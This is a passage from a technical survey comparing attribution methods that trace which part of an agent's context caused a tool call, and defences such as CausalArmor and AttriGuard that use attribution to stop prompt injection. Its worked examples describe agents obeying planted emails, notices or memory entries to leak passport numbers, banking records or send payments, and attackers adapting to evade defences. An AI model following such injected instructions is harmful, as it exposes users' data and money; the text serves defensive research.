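Separating the trajectories by the distance between cause and behaviour helps explain the reversal. A cause is adjacent if it comes immediately before the behaviour, and distant if at least one other component lies between them.

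| Behaviour | Cause | Trajectories | Leave-one-out | Incremental scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned action | Adjacent | 117 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Task-aligned action | Distant | 292 | 0.120 | 0.469 |
| Unsafe action | Adjacent | 189 | 0.852 | 0.413 |
| Unsafe action | Distant | 342 | 0.368 | 0.301 |
| Safety refusal | Adjacent | 205 | 0.946 | 0.180 |
| Safety refusal | Distant | 204 | 0.446 | 0.127 |

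The perfect scores in the top row mean little because the action in those runs usually follows the user's request directly, leaving the system prompt as the only other candidate.

These figures also put a lower limit on how often the methods disagree. If one method is right in 194 of 205 trajectories and the other in 37, they must choose different components in at least 157. Adding up the differences in all six rows shows that leave-one-out and incremental scoring rank different components first in at least 430 trajectories, or 32% of the total. The true number is probably higher, because the methods can also choose different wrong components on the same run. Earlier studies measured such disagreement on tabular data and short texts, whereas here it affects which part of an agent's history an investigator would examine first.

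For adjacent causes, the labelled component is the last one, so both methods give it the same score. If leave-one-out identifies it and incremental scoring doesn't, some earlier component must have had a larger gain when it first appeared. This happened in at least 157 refusals and 83 unsafe actions.

This is probably because the first messages establish the topic, language and format, which raises the probability of everything the agent later writes. A refusal is a paragraph of ordinary prose to a user, and almost any such paragraph is extremely improbable before the conversation starts. Deleting one of the first messages from the finished trajectory has much less effect, because the later messages contain the same information.

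The rankings fit this explanation. For adjacent refusals, incremental scoring had a Hit@1 of 0.180 but a mean reciprocal rank of 0.554. When the labelled component wasn't first, its reciprocal rank therefore averaged about 0.46, close to the 0.5 of second place, so usually only one component outranked it.

A bias toward early text could explain both why incremental scoring failed on refusals and why it did best on task-aligned actions, where the labelled cause is typically the user's request near the start.

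Liu and colleagues also tested incremental scoring with three small proxy models on their benchmark of questions about GPT-4.1's actions. With Granite 3.3-2B, the method ranked the labelled step first for only one of 1,041 questions, but in the top three for 42% of them. The median context in that part of the benchmark has 23 steps, so random guessing would rank the labelled step first more often. This result is consistent with the opening of the context dominating the gains. The labelled step came first for 7% of questions with SmolLM3-3B and 26% with Qwen3.5-2B, so the size of the problem depends on the model that computes the probabilities.

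Chen and colleagues don't name the model they used to compute their scores. If it wasn't the model that acted in the recorded runs, the scores describe a proxy, and another proxy could have given quite different scores. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the choice of proxy even changed whether leave-one-out or ContextCite ranked higher.

Leave-one-out has a different weakness, clearest for task-aligned actions with distant causes. The average distance in those 292 trajectories works out to about four components. If the labelled request always comes second, after the system prompt, there are about five candidates on average, so random guessing would be right at least 20% of the time. Leave-one-out was right 12% of the time, so it must have systematically scored other components higher than the request.

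The invoice example suggests that leave-one-out would tend to find the source of a call's arguments instead of the request behind the action. By the time the agent acts, its own earlier calls show what the task is, so deleting the request changes little. Deleting the latest tool result lowers the log-probability far more, because it can remove an account number or a date that the call contains. This is an inference from how the score works, since the benchmark doesn't label arguments separately.

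The same reasoning may explain why leave-one-out does so well on unsafe actions with adjacent causes. A planted email often contains both the instruction to act and the address to use. When the call comes right after the email, no reasoning in between has repeated either, so deleting the email removes both the reason for the call and some of its arguments. When other steps come between them, those steps can repeat the instruction and the address, and Hit@1 falls from 0.852 to 0.368.

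### Steps that prepare an attack and steps that carry it out

For some unsafe actions, Chen and colleagues labelled other components as well as the primary cause. An attack chain contains the steps through which an attacker's influence spreads, and an execution chain contains the steps through which the agent carries out the unsafe behaviour.

In one example, a user builds up a pretext over several messages and then gives an instruction that leads the agent to access credentials. The early messages form the attack chain, the instruction is the primary cause, and the agent's subsequent tool use forms the execution chain. In another, an instruction stored in memory leads the agent to disclose banking records, and the tool operations between the instruction and the disclosure form the execution chain.

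The next table shows the average share of a chain's components that each method ranked in its top three, with the three trajectory sources combined.

| Method | 127 attack chains | 214 execution chains |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 23% | 77% |
| Incremental scoring | 37% | 42% |

Leave-one-out is much better at finding the steps that carried out an attack than the steps that prepared for it, as expected if it mainly measures direct effects. The agent's last few operations usually come shortly before the final action and supply the values it uses. A pretext from several turns earlier affects the action mostly through the messages and decisions that followed it, which stay in the context when leave-one-out deletes the pretext.

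Incremental scoring measures the pretext before those later messages appear, so it gives the pretext more credit. On the Stage trajectories, which contain most of the attack chains, it found 47% of the attack steps and 26% of the execution steps, while leave-one-out found 21% of the attack steps and 64% of the execution steps. But incremental scoring found none of the attack steps in the 30 AgentDojo trajectories that had an attack chain, so its advantage in finding attack steps depends on the type of attack.

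On the Canary trajectories, leave-one-out put 90% of the execution steps in its top three but ranked the primary cause of unsafe actions first only 32.5% of the time. An investigator working down such a ranking would learn how the agent leaked the data before learning what prompted the leak. These results suggest that execution steps can be easier than primary causes for leave-one-out to recover, although Chen and colleagues describe chains as consistently harder.

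An investigator could use the two rankings together. A component that scores high when first revealed but low when deleted probably influenced the action through later text or is repeated later. A component with the opposite pattern completes something that earlier text could not do alone. The investigator would still need to handle the large gains at the start of a trajectory separately, for example by scoring only components that appear after the user's request.

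### What the labels record

Chen and colleagues produced their labels with an LLM's help. A program then checked that each cause came before the behaviour and that each chain was in order, and a second LLM step checked whether the labels fitted the definitions. Labels that failed either check went back to an LLM for repair. The paper also reports human review but gives no figure for how often reviewers agreed.

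An LLM's labels also measure how plausible an explanation is, and the LLM may miss the same things as the agents it labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some trajectories may have other plausible explanations.

Allowing only one primary cause creates another difficulty. The rule is meant to make annotation less ambiguous than it would be with an unordered list of equal causes, and to separate the root cause from the steps that passed it on. But if two emails contain the same instruction, only one can be labelled as the primary cause, and a method that ranks the other first gets no credit. If an attacker has split the instruction between the emails, still only one of them can be labelled, even though each contains half of the instruction.

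Liu and colleagues object that naming a single cause also leaves unclear what that cause explains. In their example, an airline agent cancels a reservation. The policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it chose to cancel, while the reservation number came from the customer's original request. Their benchmark therefore labels each question about a call separately, so one call can have several correct sources.

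Even with specific questions, the right label was sometimes debatable. At least one of two experienced reviewers flagged 246 of the benchmark's 1,396 labels (17.6%), in every case because another source was also plausible. Most of leave-one-out's errors were on unflagged questions, and excluding the flagged ones raised its Hit@1 only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.49 with the Qwen proxy and from 0.34 to 0.36 with SmolLM.

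Even when a label is clear, deletion can point to a different source. In one example from this benchmark, a customer gives an email address, the agent's search finds no account, and the agent searches again after the customer supplies another address. The question is why the agent repeated the search, and the labelled source is the first, failed search. But the second call contains the new address, so deleting the customer's correction would probably lower the call's log-probability most. The deletion score would therefore identify where the call's argument came from rather than why a second search was necessary, which is what the label explains.

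Labels for task-aligned actions have a similar problem. The label is typically the user's request, because the request gave the agent its task. This is closer to a judgement about who authorised the action than to a measurement of influence. Leave-one-out is marked wrong when it ranks a tool result above the request, even though the tool result may have had the larger effect on that call.

The unsafe actions from AgentDojo provide firmer evidence because the benchmark's designers planted the attacks. If the agent does something that the planted instructions call for and the user never requested, there is good reason to think the instructions caused the action, regardless of an annotator's judgment. On these 231 trajectories, leave-one-out had a Hit@1 of 0.602 and incremental scoring had 0.351.

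A correct answer at this level can still be too broad to identify which text caused the call. In the inbox example, one `read_inbox` call returns all three emails, and the benchmark would treat that result as a single component. Ranking it first would count as a success, but it contains both the stranger's instruction and the booking confirmation with the passport number. Deleting it would remove both, so its score couldn't show how much each contributed. To find out, the investigator would have to score the individual emails or sentences.

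## CausalArmor and AttriGuard: deleting text or rewriting it

A defence against prompt injection has only seconds to work out which text led to a tool call before the software runs it, whereas an investigator can spend hours on this after an incident. CausalArmor and AttriGuard both use attribution for this defence, but with different baselines. CausalArmor deletes tool results, while AttriGuard rewrites them to keep their facts and weaken their commands.

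### CausalArmor's comparison

CausalArmor steps in when an agent proposes a privileged action, meaning one that could do lasting harm, such as sending a message or moving money. It deletes the user's request, then each tool result in turn, and records how far the log-probability of the proposed action falls. Kim and colleagues define the score of a piece of text $X$ for an action $Y$ in context $C$ as

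$$\bar\Delta_X = \frac{\log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)}{|Y|}$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of tokens in the action. The system flags a tool result $S$ if

$$\bar\Delta_S > \bar\Delta_U - \tau$$

where $U$ is the user's request and $\tau$ is a margin that sets how strict the test is. At the default of $\tau = 0$, the system flags any tool result that scores higher than the request. Raising $\tau$ flags more results, and a very large value flags all of them.

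The next table shows the results of the test for the hijacked inbox and for the assistant that pays an electrician's invoice. Each call has 40 tokens. The inbox numbers are invented, and the invoice numbers come from the earlier example.

| Call | Drop without the request | Drop without the tool result | Scores per token | Flagged at τ = 0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport number sent to a stranger | 2 | 48 | 0.05 and 1.20 | Yes |
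| Electrician's invoice paid | 5 | 23 | 0.125 and 0.575 | Yes |

The system flags the invoice too, although the user wanted the payment, because only the invoice contains the account number. When $\tau$ is zero, dividing by length doesn't affect either verdict, since both scores for a call have the same divisor. It can matter for other values. With a margin of $\tau = -0.5$, a tool result is flagged only if it leads by more than 0.5 per token, so the system flags the inbox (a lead of 1.15) but not the invoice (0.45).

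Kim and colleagues expect the user's request to outweigh the tool results in ordinary runs, and their average scores on AgentDojo fit this. In successful attacks, the injected result outweighed the request. But Chen and colleagues found that leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause, typically the user's request, first for only 37% of task-aligned actions. Chen and colleagues didn't limit their runs to privileged actions, so both findings could be right, but cases like the invoice may still be common.

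### What happens to flagged text

When a tool result is flagged, the system has another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, clean the text instead of blocking the call. Gemini removes any instructions and keeps the facts relevant to the user's request. The system then blanks out the agent's later reasoning and lets the agent choose its action again. If the cleaned invoice still contains the account number, the agent can still pay it, so a false flag may only delay the payment.

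This table compares CausalArmor with an undefended agent and with PromptArmor. PromptArmor has an LLM clean tool results without computing attribution scores. Attack success on AgentDojo is the average over three kinds of attack, and time is relative to the undefended agent.

| Agent | Defence | Attack success | Benign tasks completed | Time on benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 17.2% | 53.6% | 1.00 |
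| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PromptArmor | 0.3% | 41.2% | 2.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CausalArmor | 0.5% | 56.3% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 8.2% | 89.4% | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | PromptArmor | 0.0% | 74.2% | 2.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | CausalArmor | 0.2% | 82.5% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 6.5% | 92.8% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | PromptArmor | 0.2% | 77.3% | 1.78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | CausalArmor | 0.1% | 86.6% | 1.22 |

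PromptArmor stopped attacks about as well as CausalArmor, so the attribution scores added little security. They mainly let the system leave most tool results alone, which saved time and raised the completion rate on benign tasks by 8 to 15 percentage points. Even so, the two stronger agents' completion rates on these tasks were 6 to 7 points lower than without a defence.

DoomArena is a harder benchmark, in which an attacking LLM tailors its injections to each customer-service conversation. With Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, CausalArmor reduced attack success from 88.87% to 3.65%. Benign utility, the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, fell from 73.57% to 70.96%. PiGuard, a classifier trained to recognise injected text, let through 5.57% of attacks but reduced benign utility to 55.13%.

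Averaged across all models and attacks, masking the reasoning reduced attack success from 1.75% to 0.29%, while benign utility stayed at about 75%. In one example, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and follow its instructions. The notice announces a rent increase of 100 and also contains a planted demand for a payment. When the system cleaned the notice but kept the reasoning, the agent still sent the money, evidently because the planted demand still influenced it through the reasoning. When the system also masked the reasoning, the agent went back to the rent and looked up the scheduled payment.

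### Scores from a different model

Closed models rarely expose token probabilities, so Kim and colleagues computed the scores with Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model, whichever model the agent used. To test this substitution, they measured attack success against a Gemini 3 Pro agent using proxy models of several sizes and families. Proxies with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all.

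This validates Gemma as part of a defence, but not as a measure of what influenced Gemini. For the latter, Kim and colleagues cite *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024), which developed several ways to approximate leave-one-out scores. It reuses stored computations, deletes whole paragraphs before single sentences, and replaces a large model with a smaller one from the same family. The smaller model only computes how probable the large model's answer is with and without each sentence. Together, these shortcuts made scoring up to 300 times faster.

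Liu, Kandpal and Raffel compared scores for sentences in HotpotQA. The scores from Llama 8B had a correlation of 0.94 with those from Llama 70B, and a model with 1 billion parameters reached 0.88. The contexts averaged 41 sentences, and the 8B model's top ten included 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores under the 70B model. Proxies from a different family did somewhat worse, which matters for CausalArmor because Gemma and Claude come from different developers.

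A high correlation can also come mostly from a few obvious sentences. Suppose one sentence out of 41 scores 10 under both models, and the other 40 scores are independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation is about 0.91, even though the two models' scores for those 40 sentences are unrelated. Such scores can be used to find the one decisive sentence, but not to rank the rest.

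Agreement was much weaker in a newer and broader test. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) deleted sentences from 3,270 prompts with yes/no questions and compared the effects across eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They report the squared correlation, $r^2$. AttriBoT's correlation of 0.94 is equivalent to an $r^2$ of 0.88.

| Pairs of models | Lowest r² | Median r² | Highest r² |
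|---|---|---|---|
| Open and open | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Open and closed | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| All pairs | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

The highest value came from two versions of Llama 70B. For an open proxy and a closed model, the median corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64. The models' answers agreed more closely, with a median $r^2$ of 0.72 over all pairs, so a proxy that gives the same answer as the agent may depend on different sentences than the agent does. Part of this gap arises because two models that are usually right will agree on yes-or-no answers. Among questions with the same correct answer, the models' confidence agreed less closely.

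Average attention weights were strongly correlated between open models (median $r^2$ of 0.90), but one model's attention explained less than 1% of the variation in another's deletion effects. This is a reason to be cautious about AttnTrace, which used Llama's attention to explain GPT-5's answers, although AttnTrace summarises attention differently.

The two studies measured different outputs, and a tool call contains something like both. Its arguments resemble the answers in AttriBoT's test, which often repeat facts from the context. No model can guess the passport number without the booking confirmation, so nearly every proxy will show a large drop in the number's probability when the confirmation is removed. The choice between `send_email` and a summary is closer to a yes/no question, where models' scores agreed less. A proxy is therefore probably better at finding where an argument came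 from than why the agent acted. Because the arguments account for most of a whole call's log-probability, two models' scores for the call could also correlate strongly even if their scores for the decision did not.

Kim and colleagues used only closed agents, so they could not compare Gemma's scores with the agents' own. An open agent would allow this comparison, which should preferably score the function name and the arguments separately.

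Other work on proxies leaves the same gap. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) reports that smaller and larger models, including Llama 2, generally have low agreement on LIME and on SHAP scores. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) used the open model Qwen-8B to explain GPT-4o mini's answers and matched hand-labelled words better than a method that queried GPT-4o mini directly. Because people chose those words, the match measures plausibility. When Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues tested leave-one-out on GPT-4.1's actions, changing only the proxy moved its Hit@1 between 32% and 45%.

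### AttriGuard asks whether the call survives

He and colleagues start from the idea that tool results should supply facts and values, while the user's request should supply the reason to act. They define the control effect of the tool results on a call $c$ at step $t$ as

$$\text{CE}_t(c) = \log p_t(c) - \log p_t^{(0)}(c)$$

where $p_t(c)$ is the probability of the call given the real tool results. $p_t^{(0)}(c)$ is its probability given an ideal version of the results that contains the same task-relevant facts but doesn't steer the agent. For example, if `send_email` falls from 0.95 to 0.02, the control effect is about 3.9. If the invoice payment falls from 0.97 to 0.93, it is only 0.04.

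AttriGuard can't compute this directly, because no ideal version exists and closed models don't reveal the probabilities. It approximates the ideal version by having GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the tool results in up to three ways:

- Code-like structures become plain sentences, so `{"amount": 100, "to": "X"}` becomes "The amount is 100 and the recipient is X."
- Commands become reports in the third person. An order to send a report, for example, turns into a remark that the text mentions sending one.
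- Claims that one action requires another become weaker or disappear. If a document insists that the agent can't finish without paying A, the new version says only that paying A has some bearing on the task.

The default setting uses the first two. The system then reruns the same agent on the rewritten results, which He and colleagues call teacher-forced shadow replay. "Teacher-forced" means that the agent's earlier actions stay exactly as recorded, and the agent chooses only the next one. The real run still uses the original results, so its tool calls can include details lost in rewriting.

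A proposed call survives if the second run produces an equivalent call. The test has three steps:

1. If the second run doesn't call the same function, the system blocks the original call.
2. If it calls the function with the same arguments, apart from formatting, the original call goes ahead.
3. If only the arguments differ, an LLM compares the calls with the user's task and decides.

If the user asked only for a summary, the second run should produce no `send_email` call, so AttriGuard blocks the leak at the first step. If the user had asked for replies to every message, both runs would call `send_email`, and the third step would have to detect the stranger's address. AttriGuard should still allow the invoice payment because the rewritten invoice shows the amount owed and the account to pay.

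Survival shows which action the agent chooses, but not the size of the control effect. Suppose the agent always picks the more probable of two actions. A call that falls from 0.99 to 0.60 survives with a control effect of 0.50, while one that falls from 0.60 to 0.40 fails with a smaller effect of 0.41. The third step also makes the result less purely causal, because some calls pass for looking reasonable. The LLM judge's instructions allow a call that is a logical step towards the user's task even if the second run did something else.

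### Results and costs

To test AttriGuard on AgentDojo, He and colleagues first removed cases in which the user hands the whole decision to outside text, for example by asking the agent to complete a to-do list that an attacker can edit. Kim and colleagues' landlord example comes close to this. With AttriGuard, none of four fixed attack types ever succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on average 16.9% and 15.5% of the time, respectively. CaMeL, a defence that plans the agent's actions before it sees any outside data, also stopped every attack, but agents using it completed only 38% and 37% of benign tasks. Agents using AttriGuard completed 67% and 54%, compared with 58% and 60% for undefended agents.

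When attackers adapted to the defence, their success rate rose to 7–10% against AttriGuard and 25–82% against the other defences tested.

The second run roughly doubled the number of tokens the Llama agent read per task, from 22,770 to 45,419, and the average time rose from 14 to 41 seconds. For Gemini, the time rose from 11 to 32 seconds but the tokens increased by only 7%. He and colleagues took these measurements during attacks, and blocking a malicious call saved the tokens Gemini would have used to carry it out. The token counts exclude GPT-4.1 mini's rewriting and judging, although the times include them.

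Long tasks gave AttriGuard more chances to block a legitimate call. On travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, Llama's benign utility fell by about 20 percentage points. Even if each legitimate call had a 98% chance of being allowed, all 18 would be allowed only about 70% of the time. A blocked call doesn't prove that outside text caused the call, since the agent may have chosen a different order of steps in the second run.

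He and colleagues also varied the rewriting, with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent and under one type of attack:

| Version | Attack success | Benign tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Structures flattened only | 12.2% | 76.5% |
| Commands also rewritten (default) | 0% | 70.6% |
| Claimed requirements also weakened | 0% | 67.6% |
| Agent acts on the rewritten text itself | 0% | 61.8% |

The benign percentages are all consistent with a set of 34 tasks, where a single task changes the result by about three percentage points, so the small differences are uncertain. The bottom row may explain why AttriGuard keeps the rewritten text out of the real run.

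### What each baseline removes

Deleting the whole `read_inbox` result removes both the agent's reason for sending the email and the information it needs to fill in the arguments, so the drop reflects both losses. Rewriting the result should leave the stranger's address and the passport number in place, so most of any drop that remains should come from the change to the command. The next table extends the invented example.

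| Baseline for the tool result | Drop for the leaked passport number | Drop for the invoice payment |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 48 | 23 |
| Rewritten without its commands | 9 | 0.3 |

The leak scores only about twice as high as the legitimate payment with deletion, but 30 times as high with rewriting, even though rewriting gives both calls lower scores. Both rows are correct. The top row measures how much each call depended on everything in the tool result, and the bottom row measures how much it depended on being told to act. As with integrated gradients, the choice of baseline determines what the score measures.

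Deletion can also leave a prompt unlike those the agent normally receives. If the call to `read_inbox` remains but its result is gone, a sensible agent would probably read the inbox again. That makes every other action less likely, including harmless ones, so some of the drop is unrelated to the emails' content. Deleting the user's request causes a similar problem, because the agent then has a record of its own actions but no task.

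*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this in LIME by replacing words with fluent alternatives. The method chooses which words to keep, and an LLM fills in the others so that the text reads naturally. The LLM writes one new text for each choice of words. Of the 20 new texts, half are meant to keep the classifier's original label and half to change it. The method then fits the usual linear surrogate.

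They explained the decisions of small BERT classifiers on 150 short texts, 50 each from datasets of film reviews, hateful or offensive posts, and ungrammatical sentences. The table shows how well each method separated words that people had marked as important from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LLiMe is an earlier method in which an LLM paraphrases the text freely.

| Method | Film reviews | Hateful posts | Grammar |
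|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, with deletion | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| SHAP, with deletion | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| LLiMe | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three datasets. Mihaila and colleagues attribute LIME's poor results to broken text, which they say provides no signal about grammar. But a method with no signal would score about 0.5, and LIME scored 0.26 on grammar. It usually ranked the marked words below the others, so reversing its ranking would give about 0.74, better than LIME-LLM. The same is true for hateful posts. Something other than random noise must explain LIME's results on these two datasets, perhaps the way it assigns positive and negative signs.

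Because people marked the important words, the comparison measures plausibility. The LLM that writes the replacements may know which words people would consider important, which could improve the method's agreement with the labels without revealing more about the classifier. With the same classifier, the score on film reviews was 0.68 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the replacements and 0.58 when GPT-4.1 did. Mihaila and colleagues haven't tested the method on long inputs or on models that generate text.

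AttriGuard also relies on another model to identify commands. Its rewriting prompt tells the LLM to delete any text presented as an instruction to the AI assistant, not just rephrase it. In the inbox example, the stranger's line would probably disappear, possibly along with the address it contained. The rewriting is then a more selective form of deletion. He and colleagues wanted to avoid judging text by whether it looks like an attack, but this step partly reintroduces that judgement.

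The rewriting doesn't have to be exact, because the real run never uses the rewritten text. On one group of tasks, He and colleagues tried five models for the rewriting and judging. Attack success stayed between 0% and 1%, while benign utility ranged from 74% to 84%. An attribution score would need more precise rewriting. If the rewriting model dropped the account number from the invoice, the probability of the payment would fall, and the score would wrongly suggest that the invoice contained an order to pay.

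### Why a good gate can be a poor explanation

An attribution score has to be right about how much each piece of text contributed to a call, but a gate only has to let legitimate calls through and stop harmful ones. For example, a gate that blocked every email during a summarising task would stop the passport leak without examining the context.

CausalArmor's results could therefore look good even if many of its scores were misleading. It flags the invoice, but the cleaning step leaves the account number in place, so the user still gets the payment they wanted. Neither attack success nor benign utility would show that the system had treated the invoice as a likely attack. If it flagged both a harmless tool result and the injected one, cleaning both would still stop the attack.

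Kim and colleagues' theoretical guarantee also depends little on the accuracy of the scores. They bound the probability that an attack succeeds during a run of $T$ steps as

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T\,M\,e^{-(\beta+\gamma)}$$

where $M$ is the number of harmful actions available. $\beta$ is the agent's preference, in log-probability, for the action the user wants over any harmful one when the cleaned text is absent, and $\gamma$ is how much the cleaned text adds to that preference. With 10 steps and 5 harmful actions, a combined preference of 8 limits the probability to 1.7%, but a preference of 4 limits it only to 92%. The proof assumes that both preferences are positive after cleaning. Missing the injected result could break this assumption, but flagging harmless results wouldn't break it as long as cleaning preserved their facts.

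A faithful score can also be a poor basis for deciding whether to block a tool call. The invoice's large deletion score is correct, because the assistant needed its account number to make the payment. Ahad and colleagues found the same problem when they moved a required value from the user's message to a legitimate tool, which made the call look more like an attack.

A benchmark can count a correct attribution as a security failure. On Agent Security Bench, a second benchmark, one attack on GPT-4.1 mini still succeeded 38.5% of the time with AttriGuard, down from 94% without it. In many of the cases where the attack succeeded, according to He and colleagues, the user's own instruction asks for the sensitive action. AttriGuard attributes the action to the user and allows it, but the benchmark counts it as a successful attack.

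An investigator also learns less from AttriGuard's verdict than from a ranking. AttriGuard rewrites all the tool results at once, so a blocked call shows that the agent acted differently without their commands, but not which email contained the decisive command. The investigator could check by rewriting one email at a time and rerunning the step, which would take three more runs for the inbox if each email needed only one. But if two emails contained the same instruction, rewriting one would not reveal its effect, because the agent could still follow the other.

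## Re-running the agent from a chosen step

AttriGuard has the agent choose only one action again. An investigator with more time can restore the agent at an earlier step, change something, and let it run to the end.

### Rescoring a call and letting the agent act again

Deletion methods such as leave-one-out and ContextCite hold the recorded call fixed and measure how probable it is after a change to the context. Suppose that deleting the stranger's email makes the recorded `send_email` call very improbable. The assistant might then write the summary, but it might also read the inbox again or send the passport number to a different address. The score is the same in all three cases because these methods don't generate a new response.

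A re-run shows what the assistant does instead of the original tool call. The investigator can define the outcome as an event, such as the passport number leaving the account, so a leak in different words still counts. A re-run also includes later steps where the assistant could leak the number. If an edit lowers the probability of a leak to 10% per step, but the assistant gets five chances, it leaks in about 41% of runs.

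Re-running takes much more compute than rescoring. Rescoring takes one pass over the context and the recorded call. A re-run produces only a yes-or-no result, so the investigator needs many of them, and the model has to generate every remaining step in each one.

### Causal Agent Replay

Causal Agent Replay, the software that Shah published in June 2026, describes a run as a series of states, actions and tool results. A function supplied by the user scores the outcome from 0 to 1. The software can make five kinds of change at a step:

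- **Resample:** the same model chooses its action again, with nothing else changed.
- **Action:** the investigator dictates the action, for example by making the assistant write the summary.
- **Observation:** the investigator replaces a tool result, for example with an inbox that lacks the stranger's email.
- **Context:** the investigator edits the history the model sees at that step.
- **Policy:** a different model takes over from that step.

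The agent then decides every later step afresh.

Shah finds the responsible step by resampling. The software keeps the earlier steps as recorded and repeatedly re-runs the agent from the chosen step. It reports confidence intervals for the share of bad outcomes and for the change from the recorded run. These intervals are wide when there are few re-runs. If 8 of 20 re-runs end in a leak, the 95% interval for the leak rate (a Wilson interval, the type Shah uses) is 22% to 61%. With 40 leaks in 100 re-runs, it is 31% to 50%.

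Suppose the assistant always reads the inbox, but the stranger's email persuades it to plan a leak in only 20% of runs. It sends the number in 98% of the runs where it plans the leak and in 1% of the runs where it doesn't. Suppose also that it sent the number in the recorded run.

| Step resampled | Re-runs that leak | Change from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| Call to `read_inbox` | 20% | −80 points |
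| Reasoning that contains the plan | 20% | −80 points |
| Call to `send_email` | 98% | −2 points |
| Final summary | 100% | 0 |

Reading the inbox appears to matter as much as the plan, but only because the assistant has to write its reasoning again afterwards. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero, which here is the reasoning, and calls it the point of commitment.

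The step this rule picks depends on the number of re-runs. With 20 re-runs of the `send_email` step, all 20 will probably leak, so the step seems to have no effect. With several hundred, enough would avoid the leak for the interval to exclude zero, and the rule would pick the `send_email` call itself. Requiring a minimum effect size would prevent this.

Resampling has a more serious weakness for prompt injection. It measures how much the outcome depended on chance, so it reveals less about a text the more reliably that text controls the agent. In the earlier example, where the plan appeared in 90% of runs with the stranger's email, resampling the reasoning still produces a leak 91% of the time. If 18 of 20 re-runs leaked, the interval for the change would include zero, even though deleting the email cuts the leak rate to 1%.

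To find which text caused a call, an investigator needs to change the observation or the context. Shah's software supports both, but it assigns attribution scores to steps, not pieces of text. For a hijacked support agent, it identifies the step where the agent decided and displays the context at that step, so a reader can see the injection.

### Sharing credit between steps

Resampling one step at a time gives misleading totals when a failure needs two bad steps, just as leave-one-out does when a call needs both emails. Shah's second method computes Shapley values over steps. The value of a set of steps is the probability of a bad outcome when those steps stay as recorded and the agent chooses the rest again.

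Shah tested this on an artificial three-step process that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The scores should sum to 0.91, or $1 - 0.3^2$, which means that each of the two steps goes wrong with probability 0.3 when resampled. Resampling one while the other stays wrong lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3. Each step therefore has an effect of 0.70, and the two effects sum to 1.40. The exact Shapley value is

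$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\big] = 0.455$$

for each of them. The method estimated 0.44 and 0.45, with about 0 for the irrelevant third step and a sum of 0.909.

llmSHAP stores the result for each set and reuses it, but Shah avoids this across different orders of steps. Reusing results would hide the variation between runs and make the confidence intervals too narrow.

In another artificial process, the middle of three steps was decisive. The resampling method identified that step and found no significant effect from the one after it. These tests show that the calculations are right when the causes are known, but they involve no LLM and at most a few steps. The demonstrations with agents use simulated tools, since a re-run with a real mailbox would send real emails. Shah also warns that using an LLM to judge the outcome adds its own errors.

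### CausalFlow replaces a step with a correction

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) tests each step of a failed run by correcting it rather than resampling it. An LLM writes three slightly edited versions of the step, and the method reruns the later steps from each version. The step counts as causally responsible if at least one version turns the failure into a success.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired | Who or what checks the result |
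|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | An LLM's prediction |
| MBPP (programming) | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | Running the program |
| SealQA Hard (web search) | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | An LLM's judgement |
| MedBrowseComp (medical search) | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | An LLM's judgement |
| All | 1,299 | 555 (42.7%) | |

Only MBPP clearly involved real re-execution. According to the paper's main text, an LLM predicted the outcome on GSM8K, although one passage in the appendix describes those runs as re-executed. If the main text is right, 64% of the repairs are based on an LLM's predictions. People checked 30 repairs from each search benchmark and rejected enough to lower the estimated repair rates to 19.9% and 38.4%.

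The LLM that writes the corrections also sees the right answer, but is told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the share of successful corrections fell from 63% to 41% on SealQA Hard, hardly changed on GSM8K, and rose on MBPP. Some of the SealQA Hard corrections may therefore have succeeded by including the answer instead of fixing the mistake.

On MBPP, asking the model to criticise and rewrite its whole program repaired 80.3% of failures, about twice CausalFlow's rate. CausalFlow made smaller edits, which is useful for locating an error, but a step that can be repaired isn't necessarily the one that caused the failure. Replacing the `send_email` call with a summary would prevent the leak, so CausalFlow would attribute the leak to that call even if the assistant had already decided to leak in its reasoning. Bonagiri and colleagues had no labels for the true causes, and the precision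 they report, 0.68 to 0.84, is the share of flagged steps with a working correction.

### Methods that only read the transcript

Giving an LLM the log of a failed run and asking which step caused the failure takes much less compute than re-running the agent. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) created the Who&When benchmark to test this approach, using annotated failure logs from 127 multi-agent LLM systems. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the exact step in 14.2%. Shah cites the 14% figure as a reason to intervene instead, as do Bonagiri and colleagues.

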